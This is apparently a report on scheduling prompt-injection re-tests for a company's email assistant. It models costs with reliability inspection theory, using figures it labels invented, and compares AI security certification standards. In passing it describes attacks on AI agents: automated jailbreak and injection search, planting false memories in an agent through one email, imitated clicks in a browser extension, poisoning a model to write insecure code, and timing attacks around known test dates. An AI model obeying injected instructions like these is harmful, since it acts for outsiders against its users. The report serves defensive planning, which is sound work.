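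Published costs for automated attackers are much lower than $2,000. *Agent Against Agent* describes PIMiner, a prompt injection tool that cost about $20 in model fees to train, excluding a coding assistant subscription. *T-MAP* (2026) reports costs under $5 for most of its test environments, although the target model alone cost $20.51 when the researchers used Opus 4.6. Two runs of *AutoRISE* (2026), which searches for jailbreaks, cost $115.85. None of these figures includes the researchers' time, and the lowest come from attacks on inexpensive models.

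At $0.25 each, the company's $2,000 would buy at most 8,000 attempts, or 200 per scenario, with nothing left for the attacker model or the judge. It could use the 200 on one long search or on four separate searches of 50. Separate searches give more independent trials and protect against a single search getting stuck on a poor idea. But short searches can miss weaknesses that take a long time to find. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, two defences failed only after more than 240 rounds. A reasonable compromise is to run short searches in every scenario and long ones in the few where a successful attack would do the most damage.

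Scoring can account for much of the cost. It took 54% to 72% of the spending on AutoRISE's runs, because three models scored every response. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), an evaluation of web-search agents, scoring took about $1,130 of a $2,943 budget. The email assistant should cost less to score, since code can check for most of its failures for almost nothing.

Human testing varies most in price. The 2025 competition described by Zou and colleagues offered $171,800 in prizes for a month of attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, or about $7,800 per model. The one analysed by Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 for 13 models, or about $3,100 each. These figures exclude the cost of running the models and the platform, and a company could hardly open its own staff's mailboxes to a public contest like these, which drew hundreds of people. Hiring two specialists for three 40-hour weeks at an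 invented rate of $100 an hour would cost $24,000, three times the price of the whole re-test. The 20 hours of manual attacks in the company's budget are a light human test, which the company should assume will miss some of the attacks that work.

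## Calculating the interval between re-tests

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that can break without anyone noticing. If a part in a hospital's standby generator fails, the staff find out only when they next start the generator. Starting it every day would waste fuel and labour, but starting it once a year could leave the hospital without backup power for months. In reliability theory, the mathematics of equipment failure, this is called the inspection problem.

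Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model for scheduling inspections in 1963. Its main assumptions, as Kaio and Osaki (1988) set out in *Inspection policies*, are that only an inspection can reveal a failure, each inspection has a fixed cost, and a failed system loses money at a steady rate until an inspection finds the failure. The best schedule is the one with the lowest expected total cost. For the email assistant, the failure is a relevant attack that the company hasn't discovered, and the inspection is a full re-test.

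This theory applies to prompt injection only by analogy. The closest published use appears to be *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which draws on inspection models to decide when a user should confirm an AI agent's steps, and notes that confirming takes the user's effort as well as money. Attacks also differ from worn parts because people devise them on purpose. The calculation is valid for the company only if attacks arrive and cause losses roughly as the model assumes.

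### Balancing tests against late discovery

The calculation uses four quantities. All the values for the email assistant, here and below, are invented.

- c is the cost of one full re-test, $8,000.
- r is the arrival rate, two relevant attacks a year.
- L is the loss per year from each undiscovered attack, $120,000 (or $10,000 a month).
- T is the re-test interval in years.

The company runs 1/T tests a year, which cost c/T. If an attack is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, it waits half an interval on average before the next one. The chapter *Inspection Policies* in Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* derives the same average for machines. Each attack therefore costs LT/2, and r of them arrive each year:

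yearly cost = c/T + rLT/2

| Re-test interval | Tests | Late discovery | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $96,000 | $10,000 | $106,000 |
| Two months | $48,000 | $20,000 | $68,000 |
| Three months | $32,000 | $30,000 | $62,000 |
| Six months | $16,000 | $60,000 | $76,000 |
| One year | $8,000 | $120,000 | $128,000 |

A longer interval saves money on tests but adds to the losses. The cheapest interval is the one at which a small increase would save exactly as much as it adds. In calculus terms, the slope of the cost, −c/T² + rL/2, is zero there, which gives

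T = √(2c/(rL))

For the assistant, the best interval is √(16,000/240,000), or 0.26 years, about three months. At the best interval, re-tests and late discovery cost the same, here about $31,000 a year each. A company that already has a schedule is therefore testing too often if it spends far more on re-tests than it expects to lose through late discovery.

Nakagawa's chapter notes that the formula has the same form as a classic one for deciding how often to reorder stock. In the stock formula, the price of placing an order replaces the price of a test, and the cost of storage replaces the loss from late discovery. Both formulas use a square root, which dampens the effect of a change in any of these amounts. If a re-test became four times as expensive, the best interval would only double.

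### How wrong the inputs can be

The company knows the price of a test fairly well but has only rough estimates of r and L. Fortunately, the yearly cost changes slowly near its minimum. If the company uses k times the best interval, its cost is (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum, so doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by 25%. The best interval depends on the square root of the arrival rate, so an arrival rate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which also raises the cost by 25%.

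One year of screening gave the company a plausible range of 0.4 to 4.8 attacks a year. The table uses invented figures to show what testing every three months would cost across that range.

| True arrival rate | Best interval | Yearly cost at the best interval | Yearly cost with three-monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.9 months | $27,700 | $38,000 |
| 2 | 3.1 months | $62,000 | $62,000 |
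| 4.8 | 2.0 months | $96,000 | $104,000 |

Even at the ends of the range, the company overspends by at most about $10,000 a year. But a well-chosen interval can't make the total cost predictable. At 4.8 attacks a year, the company would pay $104,000 instead of the $62,000 it expected, and changing the interval would save at most $8,000 of that.

Errors in r and L compound when they are in the same direction. If the company underestimates both by a factor of four, its interval is four times too long and its cost is more than double the minimum. L needs particular care, because the company can count attacks but may never learn how much an undiscovered attack cost it.

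An interval that is too long costs the same on average as one that is too short by the same factor, but the longer one is riskier. At half the best interval, the company would pay $62,000 for tests and expect to lose about $15,000 to attacks. At double the best interval, it would pay about $15,000 for tests and expect to lose $62,000 to attacks. Losses to attacks are less predictable than the price of tests, so a company that dislikes surprises should choose the shorter interval when in doubt.

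### Tests that miss some attacks

So far, the calculation has assumed that every test finds every relevant attack. Suppose instead that each test has a detection probability d, and that missing an attack in one round doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the next. An attack waits half an interval for its first test. Finding it takes 1/d tests on average, so it waits another 1/d − 1 intervals after that. The mean delay is

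T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

Kaio and Osaki use an equivalent expression in their model of inspections that can miss a fault. With this delay included, the interval that minimizes the yearly cost is √(c/(rL(1/d − 1/2))).

| Detection probability | Mean delay, in intervals | Best interval | Yearly cost | Break-even price of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.1 months | $62,000 | $8,000 |
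| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.5 months | $76,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.17 | 2.0 months | $95,000 | $18,700 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 months | $107,000 | $24,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.83 | 1.3 months | $148,000 | $45,300 |

The last column shows the price at which a test that found every attack would lead to the same yearly cost as the imperfect $8,000 test. If the company's test finds only half of the attacks, that price is $24,000, three times as much. Hiring two specialists for three weeks would also cost $24,000 (an invented figure), so replacing the whole re-test with their work would break even only if they found every attack.

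The company's two-team trial suggested that one test finds about 60% of working attacks (also an invented figure), which would shorten the best interval to two months. Keeping the three-month interval would cost $102,000 a year instead of $95,000. That $7,000 difference is small compared with the $33,000 a year that missed attacks cost even at the best interval, so the company should look for ways to improve the test before it changes the interval.

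Kaio and Osaki show that when inspections are imperfect, the first interval should be longer than the later ones. In one of their examples, inspections miss a fault one time in ten, and the best schedule has 15.1 units of time before the first inspection and 13.4 between later ones. The first interval is longer because the machine is certain to be working at the start, whereas after a clean inspection it might still have a fault that the inspection missed. The email assistant's baseline test could also have missed attacks, so the company has no reason to wait longer before the first re-test than between later ones.

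*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and sometimes miss faults, but a company would gain very little from using it because these inputs are so rough.

### Attacks that every round misses

The formula for imperfect tests holds only if misses are independent between rounds. If the company runs the same tool with the same techniques every time, it may miss some attacks in every round. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a test that omits a technique can overstate a system's robustness, even if it adapts its attacks well within the techniques it includes.

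Too short a search can have the same effect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested three models with default safety settings against an adaptive attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed everything, but took longer. A ten-round test of Claude would have missed the full leak, and repeating that test from scratch every month would probably have missed it each time.

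Suppose the company's test finds 60% of relevant attacks but always misses the other 40% (invented figures). It can then find only 1.2 attacks a year, and the best interval for those is √(16,000/144,000) years, or four months. Independent misses at the same 60% detection rate shortened the interval to two months, but shared misses lengthen it because each test has less to find.

The test misses the remaining 0.8 attacks a year, which cost money until something else stops them. If the company uses the pinned model for two years and attacks arrive evenly over that time, each missed attack keeps working for a year on average and costs $120,000. That comes to $96,000 a year, twice the combined cost of running the tests and finding the other attacks late. Testing every two months instead of four would raise the yearly cost by $12,000 without finding any of the missed attacks. Extending the test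 to catch half of them would save about $41,000 a year, not counting the cost of the extra work.

To find out which kind of miss it has, the company can take an attack that one round missed and a later one found, then run several new searches for it on a private copy of the assistant. If each search had an even chance of finding the attack, six searches would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. Six failures therefore suggest a gap in the method, which calls for new techniques, longer searches or different people. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4, rewarding its automated attacker for new manipulation techniques rather than for new wordings.

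### A rate that rises, or that nobody knows

Equal intervals are the best schedule only if the failure rate is constant, according to Adachi and Nishida (1983), in *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance*. The arrival rate may well rise, for example if better attacker models make old ideas practical. J. B. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) offers a simple way to handle this. Keller replaced the list of test dates with a density n(t), the number of tests per year at time t. At that moment, tests cost cn(t) a year and late discovery costs r(t)L/(2n(t)). The cheapest density is

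n(t) = √(r(t)L/(2c))

If the arrival rate quadruples, the company should test twice as often. To set the dates, it adds up the density over time and schedules a test each time the total reaches the next whole number.

In an invented example, the arrival rate rises steadily from two a year at the baseline to eight a year after two years. Under Keller's rule, the first five re-tests fall at 2.9, 5.4, 7.7, 9.8 and 11.8 months, and the interval is down to 1.6 months by the end of the second year. This schedule costs an average of about $96,000 a year. Testing every two months would cost $98,000 a year, less than 2% more.

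Work on machines and structures has found similarly small differences. Kaio and Osaki compared the best inspection schedule for a machine that wears out with three approximations. The time of the first inspection ranged from 114 to 131 units, but no approximation cost even 0.5% more than the best schedule. Chipoyera (2017), in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, found that spreading inspections evenly over a fixed period need not reduce profit seriously for a common family of failure patterns. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) found that regular inspections of single structural components cost about as much as fully optimised ones. The company can therefore use equal intervals with little loss, provided it updates its estimate of r and recalculates the interval once a year. In the invented example,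 keeping the original three-month interval for both years would cost about $107,000 a year.

Keller's rule needs care when the system has an end date, such as the retirement of the pinned model. Viscolani (1991), in *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon*, identified an oversight in two textbooks: the formula usually has no best solution when adapted to a fixed period. The adapted formula includes the cost of tests only up to the moment of failure, and includes none if no failure occurs within the period. Tests just before the end therefore add almost nothing to the calculated cost, so the calculation favours more and more of them.

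A test shortly before retirement is poor value because little time remains to prevent losses. If s is the time since the last test and R is the time left, both in years, a perfect test prevents expected losses of r × s × L × R. When a provider gives 60 days' notice, one more test of the old model is worth $8,000 only if the last one was more than about two and a half months ago. Testing the replacement is usually a better use of the money.

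If a company has no idea of the arrival rate, it can use the minimax schedule that Keller also derived, which minimises the worst-case cost when the failure probability is unknown. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extends this to inspections that are imperfect or take time. For a single attack that could appear at any point in two years, Keller's way of counting costs leads to tests after roughly 8, 14, 19, 22 and 24 months. The tests get closer together because the company has already paid for several tests by the time a late attack appears, so it has to find that attack sooner to keep the total cost down.

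This is a bad plan for the email assistant because it leaves the assistant untested for eight months and treats a late attack as worse than an early one, although the company would much prefer the late one. The company also knows something about the rate. If it assumes only that r lies between 0.4 and 4.8, it can choose the interval that minimises the largest possible overspend. That interval is 3.1 months, the same as for two attacks a year, and it limits the overspend to about $9,400 a year.

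### When losses start, overlap and stop

In the cost formula, losses begin as soon as an attack becomes known. But criminals may take a while to start using it, and the company loses nothing to an attack it finds and blocks before then. If this delay is always about g years, the best interval becomes √(2c/(rL) + g²). A delay of two months (an invented figure) would lengthen the assistant's interval from 3.1 to 3.7 months.

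Losses may also overlap, so that two attacks that both let a stranger read the mailbox do little more damage together than one. Nakagawa's chapter covers the extreme case, in which a second failure adds no loss because a failed machine can't fail again until someone repairs it. With the company's figures, that model gives a best interval of 3.8 months, but testing every three months would still cost only about 2% more than the minimum.

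The company might discover an attack without a test, perhaps because a customer asks about a strange email. Sengupta's *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models systems that eventually show signs of failure. Suppose such signs reveal each attack after six months on average (an invented figure), with the same chance of appearing each month until they do. The best interval is again 3.8 months. If signs appeared within about 2.2 months on average, scheduled tests would not be worth paying for at any interval. The general formula for this threshold is √(c/(rL)).

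A company should have good evidence before it cancels its tests because of this result. An attacker who copies invoices has a strong reason to leave no trace, and thousands of successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left no sign in the agent's reply.

An attack keeps causing losses after it is found, until the company blocks it. If blocking each one takes a month, the company loses another rL/12, or $20,000 a year. This doesn't affect the best interval, because the loss is the same however often the company tests. Cutting the repair time to a week would save about $15,000 a year. Waiting for test results adds to the losses in the same way. For machines, Adachi and Nishida also count downtime during inspections, but the company can avoid this by testing a copy while staff keep using the assistant.

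Some attacks can't be fully fixed. The company may only be able to restrict a feature, and some of the loss will continue, so L should include only the loss that discovery would prevent. If the company can prevent half of the loss, the best interval rises to 4.4 months. It shouldn't pay for a re-test if it would change nothing regardless of the result.

An attacker who knows the test dates could save an unpublished attack until just after a test, so that it lasts a full interval instead of an average of half. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, studied random dates for cases like tax inspections, where a person who knew the date would behave well just before it. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats the problem as a game between an inspector and the person being inspected.

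Testing on completely random dates, with the same chance of a test every day, raises the mean delay to a whole average interval and the company's minimum yearly cost by 41%, to about $88,000. Random dates are also less necessary here than in tax enforcement, because an attacker can't make the assistant temporarily resistant the way a taxpayer can hide an offence for a day. The company can instead keep equal intervals, choose the starting date at random and keep the dates confidential. The average delay is then the usual half an interval, provided the attacker can't observe the tests.

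### Rare, very large losses

The formula gives the same interval whether each undiscovered attack causes a steady $10,000 of damage a month or has a 1.2% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss (both examples are invented). Both average $120,000 a year, but the second could bankrupt the company.

In *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, Nakagawa (1980) suggests another way to set the interval when a failure at the wrong moment would be disastrous. The owner of a standby generator sets a limit on the chance that it is broken when the power fails, then tests it often enough to stay within that limit, rather than choosing the interval that minimises the average cost.

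For the email assistant, the equivalent is the chance that at least one undiscovered relevant attack exists at a random moment. With a perfect test and steady arrivals, that chance is

1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

Testing every three months leaves it at 21%. To reduce it to 5%, the company would have to test every 19 days, at a cost of about $155,000 a year.

In the $10 million example, quarterly tests leave the company with about a 0.3% chance of the disaster each year, compared with 1.2% for annual tests and 0.1% for monthly ones. Moving from quarterly to monthly tests would cost an extra $64,000 a year and lower the chance by 0.2 percentage points. Limiting what the assistant can do, such as by requiring a person to approve every payment, may reduce the danger more for less money.

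### The case for continuous testing

Many security specialists would consider three months far too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to red-team continuously, because a system that passes at deployment may fail after a model upgrade. The other changes it mentions are new tools and prompt edits. All three changes are good reasons to test often, but none applies to a pinned assistant that has passed its checks for silent changes.

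Attackers don't wait for the next scheduled test, which is a reason to test more often, but the cost formula already includes the damage they do between tests. Running full tests monthly instead of every three months would, each year, reduce that damage by $20,000 and increase the cost of testing by $64,000.

Continuous testing makes economic sense only if tests become much cheaper. Rearranging the formula gives rLT²/2 as the highest price per test at which the interval T is still the best one. If tests were perfect, the company should run them monthly at $833 each, weekly at $44 and daily at 90 cents. The price has to fall so steeply because halving the interval doubles the number of tests and halves the number of new attacks each one can find.

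Automated tools are getting closer to such prices. *REPRO* (2026) describes a tool that needs a median of 24 queries to the target per behaviour, and recommends running it after every model update or prompt change. At the company's hypothetical price of $0.25 a run, 24 attempts in each of 40 scenarios would cost $240. If that sweep found every relevant attack, the best interval would be 16 days.

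A sweep almost certainly wouldn't find every relevant attack, so the company should compare a mixture of sweeps and full tests with full tests alone. In the table, the sweep always finds the same share of relevant attacks, and the full test finds the rest. All the figures are invented.

| Share the sweep finds | Interval between sweeps | Interval between full tests | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
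| None (no sweeps) | | 3.1 months | $62,000 |
| 30% | 1.0 month | 3.7 months | $58,000 |
| 70% | 0.6 months | 5.7 months | $43,000 |

Savings rise from 7% when sweeps find 30% of the attacks to almost a third when they find 70%. The $240 excludes the staff time needed to add newly published attacks. Without that work, the share of attacks that sweeps find could fall towards zero.

The company can measure the sweep's share by running the sweep just before each full test, then calculating what fraction of all the attacks found by either test the sweep found. It shouldn't lengthen the interval between full tests until it has measured this. A trigger that starts a test when a serious new attack becomes public can also justify a longer interval, but only once the company has evidence that the trigger works reliably.

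Frequent full tests make sense for systems with more at stake. At $8,000 a test and two relevant attacks a year, monthly testing is the cheapest schedule if each undiscovered attack costs $96,000 a month. An assistant that can approve large payments on its own could plausibly reach that figure.

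## Intervals set by standards and certificates

The company may not be free to use the interval it calculates. A customer may refuse to let its invoices pass through the email assistant unless the company holds a security certificate, and some certificates set a minimum frequency for tests. If the certificate requires tests more often than the calculated three months, the company has to follow the certificate. A company that tests only as often as a less demanding certificate requires can pass its audits and still test too rarely.

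### Annual tests

HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has drafted a requirement for assessing the security of AI systems, for example by red teaming. A company must assess a system before it deploys a new model, before it deploys new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least annually after that, even if the system has not changed. It must also address the risks that the assessments reveal. The final wording may differ, so a company that wants the certificate should check the current specification.

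The first trigger would apply to the email assistant when the provider retires the pinned model, and the second would apply if the company moved to another cloud platform. Neither trigger clearly covers editing the system prompt or giving the assistant wider access to mailboxes, although these changes can make the assistant easier to attack or a successful attack more damaging.

The draft's examples of AI threats are poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model inversion (reconstructing that data from the model's responses). Its references include advice on prompt injection from OWASP, a software security non-profit, but the requirement doesn't mention prompt injection or attacks published since the last test.

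HITRUST says its certificates last one or two years, depending on the type of assessment. A company with a two-year certificate would therefore still need a test partway through. HITRUST's *HAA 2024-008* (2024) sets the pass mark as an average across all the AI security requirements in the assessment, 83 for one type and 62 for the other, so high scores on other requirements might make up for weak testing.

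The *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tell auditors to check that independent audits take place at least every 12 months and to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. They also call for assessments in response to "significant changes or emerging risks", which could include a new class of attack on an unchanged assistant. However, an audit may not involve testing, because the Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* ask for adversarial testing only "where applicable", which gives an assessor some freedom to rely on documents instead.

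### Quarterly tests for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a voluntary certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched it in 2025. The certificate is valid for twelve months, and the consultancy CompliancePoint says the holder needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it valid.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), includes the July 2026 text of the standard. Five requirements call for outside experts to test an agent at least every three months. One of them covers unauthorized actions through software tools, such as forwarding a user's mail to a stranger. A control listed under the prompt injection requirement calls for "comprehensive adversarial testing at least quarterly", though the requirement itself sets no period.

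That control doesn't expressly require tests to include newly published attacks. It suggests basing the list of attack types on NIST's 2023 taxonomy, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same submission. The standard is more explicit about keeping detectors up to date. A separate control on detecting hostile input calls for quarterly reviews that take account of emerging techniques.

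In practice, the tests probably include some new attacks. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes a library of more than 5,000 scenarios that grows every quarter, though it adds that many are versions of the same kind of attack. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, says the scenarios come from real-world incidents. A library built from incidents may leave out attacks that researchers have published but nobody has yet used.

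AIUC runs the recurring tests itself, while accredited firms audit a client's policies and controls. BSI, for example, offers only the audit of operational controls. The email assistant's owner therefore can't assume its own $8,000 re-test (an invented price) would count towards the certificate, and may have to pay for both. It should ask AIUC whether the quarterly test includes sending hostile emails and calendar invitations to the assistant. If so, the owner could spend more of its own budget on techniques the AIUC test doesn't cover.

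AIUC-1 also requires internal tests before a company deploys certain changes. Its examples of changes that need approval include a different model, material edits to the system prompt, and added or removed safeguards. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC also lists changes in "the threat environment" among the events that should lead a bank to reassess a system. That trigger would cover a new attack on an unchanged assistant, but the certificate does not include it as a condition.

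An AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, not the latest quarterly test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask for the most recent test results. He also advises them to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, since the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and the seller chooses what to certify. Mindgard reports that AIUC has not published a procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test.

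### A frequency that depends on risk

*Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) sets out how US federal agencies should monitor their security. NIST published the guide as Special Publication 800-137, and other organizations can use it voluntarily. It explains that "continuous" monitoring means assessing security controls at a frequency "sufficient to support risk-based security decisions". It also cites the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) of 2002, which required agencies to assess their controls as often as the risk warranted, but at least annually.

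The guide describes what a monitoring strategy should consider, and most of these factors correspond to the email assistant's figures, which are all invented.

| Consideration in the guide | What it means for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| The organization's tolerance for risk | Three-monthly tests minimise the average cost, but limiting the chance of an undiscovered attack to 5% would take a test every 19 days |
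| Awareness of threats and vulnerabilities | Screening suggests that two relevant attacks become known each year |
| Knowledge of changes to systems and their surroundings | Configuration checks run every night, and the company reviews the loss estimate when staff put the assistant to new uses |
| Priorities when resources are limited | A full re-test costs $8,000, which the company could spend on restricting the assistant instead |

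Dempsey and colleagues recommend automated monitoring where possible, but say organizations must also regularly assess controls that are hard to monitor automatically. This supports running automated checks between full re-tests that include human testers. A company that follows the guide can defend its interval to an auditor by showing the estimates behind it. However, the guide predates today's language models, so it does not cover how hard a prompt injection test should be.

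### How the rules compare

| Rule | Longest interval | Events that call for a test or assessment | Who does it | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST (draft) | One year | A new model, or new or significantly modified infrastructure | The organization | Not expressly required |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 12 months between audits | Significant changes or emerging risks | Independent assessors | Emerging risks call for an assessment |
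| AIUC-1, from AIUC | Three months | Changes that need formal approval | AIUC every quarter, and the company before it deploys a change | Not expressly required in the prompt injection test |
| NIST SP 800-137, by Dempsey and colleagues | Depends on risk, with FISMA's one-year limit for federal agencies | Depends on the organization's monitoring strategy | The organization | The strategy includes awareness of new threats |

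A company that had to satisfy all four would have to test at least every three months. That is close to the 3.1 months calculated for the email assistant, but only because of the figures invented for that example.

### Where the year and the quarter come from

Neither HITRUST's draft requirement nor the text of AIUC-1 gives evidence for its interval. The Cloud Security Alliance says annual assessments identify vulnerabilities and allow for "proactive mitigation and continuous improvement". That supports assessing a system, but it would support a six-month interval just as well. Cabahu, a consultancy that helps companies prepare for AIUC-1, says the quarterly tests keep up with changes in AI risks and ways of reducing them, but it offers no data on how much changes in three months.

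There appears to be no direct measurement of how quickly test results for language models age, so the standards bodies could hardly cite one. FISMA set the annual minimum in 2002 for government computer systems in general, long before prompt injection became a problem. A yearly interval also fits conveniently with budgets and audits.

AIUC is well placed to collect the missing evidence because it tests many agents every quarter. Some of these agents presumably stay the same between tests, so AIUC could count how many newly published attacks work on them after three, six and nine months. It could publish the totals without naming any customer.

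### The case for a fixed minimum

An auditor can easily check a fixed interval. HITRUST suggests that assessors sample security reports and confirm that the tests took place at least annually. Checking a calculated interval takes much longer, because the auditor has to judge whether the company's estimates are reasonable.

Those estimates are also easy to adjust. A manager who wanted to save money could halve the estimated arrival rate and monthly loss, which would double the email assistant's interval from about three months to six. Both new figures could look plausible, since the company has little evidence about either. A fixed minimum testing frequency limits how much such optimistic estimates can lengthen the interval.

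A certificate gives the security team a re-test deadline that other departments can't easily move. This helps because postponing a test of an unchanged system is tempting when nothing seems to be wrong. With the invented figures, skipping one quarterly re-test saves $8,000 but adds about $15,000 in expected losses, because attacks from the first three months go unnoticed for another three. The company sees the saving in its current budget but may never trace the losses to the missed test.

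An annual rule would also require a company to re-test a pinned assistant that it would otherwise test only after changes, even if nobody there followed the research.

### The case against a fixed minimum

The same interval can't suit systems with very different stakes. The table uses invented figures to compare three systems, each with an $8,000 re-test and two relevant attacks a year. It assumes that every test finds every relevant attack.

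| System | Monthly loss per undiscovered attack | Yearly cost with annual tests | Yearly cost with quarterly tests | Best interval and its yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter sorter | $100 | $9,200 | $32,300 | 31 months, $6,200 |
| Email assistant | $10,000 | $128,000 | $62,000 | 3.1 months, $62,000 |
| Assistant that approves large payments | $96,000 | $1,160,000 | $320,000 | 1 month, $192,000 |

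A quarterly rule would make the newsletter sorter's owner spend $32,000 a year on tests to prevent very small losses. If the owner planned to replace the sorter after two years, even one re-test halfway through would prevent only $2,400 in losses. The payment assistant's owner, by contrast, might wrongly treat the quarterly minimum as enough. Quarterly testing would satisfy AIUC-1's timetable but leave that owner $128,000 a year worse off than monthly testing would.

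A rule that specifies only a date also encourages cheap tests. At the invented price of $0.25 a run, the company could replay its five original attacks five times in all 40 scenarios for $250 and meet the deadline without trying any new attacks. HITRUST's draft wording sets no minimum number of attempts and doesn't require adaptive attacks, though a careful assessor might still reject such a test. AIUC-1 is harder to abuse this way because AIUC chooses the scenarios.

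Both objections are good reasons to improve fixed minimums rather than abolish them. FISMA's approach, in which risk determines the frequency but tests can be no more than a year apart, seems better than one interval for everyone. An annual limit still prevents indefinite delay, and it costs the newsletter sorter's owner about $3,000 a year more than the best interval, compared with $26,000 for a quarterly limit. Rules could discourage empty tests by requiring each report to list the newly published attacks that the testers tried, with their publication dates. An auditor could check that list almost as easily as the date of the test.

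### AIUC's interest in insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Insurance is central to its plans. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist expects insurance for AI agents to become mainstream within a few years.

Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC could gain customers by making its tests easy to pass. The companies seeking certificates also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business.

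AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. This is reasonable, but the incentive is weaker than it first appears. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies and earns commission, while a partner insurer pays the claims. Some of the commission may depend on the size of the losses, so AIUC could lose income after a bad year without bearing the full cost. Mindgard sells AI security testing and has its own interest in how companies choose to test.

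The incentive also depends on whether the certified company buys the insurance. If a company gets its assistant certified but buys no policy, AIUC loses some reputation when the assistant is attacked, but no commission. The incentive the founders describe then gives little protection to a customer who relies on the certificate.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warned that reliance on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This warning also applies to AIUC's own scenario library, because if the library lacks a technique, every certified agent vulnerable to that technique could keep passing.

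## Writing the schedule and acting on the results

The email assistant's schedule needs a date for the next full re-test and a list of events that trigger a test before then. In the invented example, the date is about three months after the last full re-test, or sooner if a certificate requires it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends planning regular reassessments but leaves the timing to the developer.

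### Five triggers

Most triggers should start a targeted check, which is much smaller than a full re-test. A tester runs one new attack five times in each of the 40 test scenarios. At the company's hypothetical prices, this costs $500: $50 for the 200 runs and $450 for four and a half hours of staff time.

The deadlines and roles in this table are also invented.

| Trigger | What counts | Test it starts | Deadline | Person responsible |
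|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technique | An attack passes the screening questions | Targeted check | One week | The employee who screens attacks |
| Public break of the same model | Someone demonstrates an attack on the pinned model itself | Targeted check, then a long automated search in the few most damaging scenarios | Two working days | The employee who screens attacks |
| Incident | The assistant appears to have followed an outsider's instruction | Reproduce the attack on a private copy, then run a full re-test if the technique is new | Restrict the tool the same day, reproduce within three days | The head of security |
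| Change alarm | A configuration check or weekly comparison finds a difference | Find the cause, and run a full re-test if nobody can | Two working days | The engineer who runs the assistant |
| Greater exposure | The assistant gets new users, data or powers | Revise the loss estimate and test any new attacker goals | Before the change takes effect | The manager who wants the change |

The company can't know whether a new technique is a relevant attack until somebody tries it, so any technique that passes the screening should trigger a check. Each person also needs a deputy, because new attacks may appear while that person is on holiday.

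If someone publicly breaks the model's safeguards, the company may lose access to the model as well as face a security risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. The company should know which model it would switch to at short notice. It also shouldn't rely on its provider for warnings, because AI Frontiers reports that outsiders often have no way to tell the developer about a jailbreak.

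Logs can reveal an incident early. David C advises recording the model's input, output and tool use, and investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. These checks won't catch an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the system.

### Four disclosures in ten days

A series of disclosures in July 2026 is a useful test of these triggers. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four pieces of research, only three of which are attacks.

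Manifold Security found that a browser extension could imitate a user's click in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, another extension, and start a task that reads the user's email. A second team planted false memories in an agent by sending it a single email. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep spent about an hour and less than £75 poisoning an open-weight model so that it wrote insecure code. A fourth team measured how often connectors, which link AI assistants to services such as Gmail, change after users have approved them.

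| Disclosure | Could it affect the email assistant? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated clicks | No, because the assistant isn't a browser extension | None, unless staff also use Claude for Chrome |
| False memories | Yes, because the attack arrives by email | Targeted check |
| Poisoned model | Not since the baseline test, because the weights are fixed | Confirm where the model came from |
| Changing connectors | Yes, if a supplier can update the mail or calendar connector | Confirm that the nightly check covers both |

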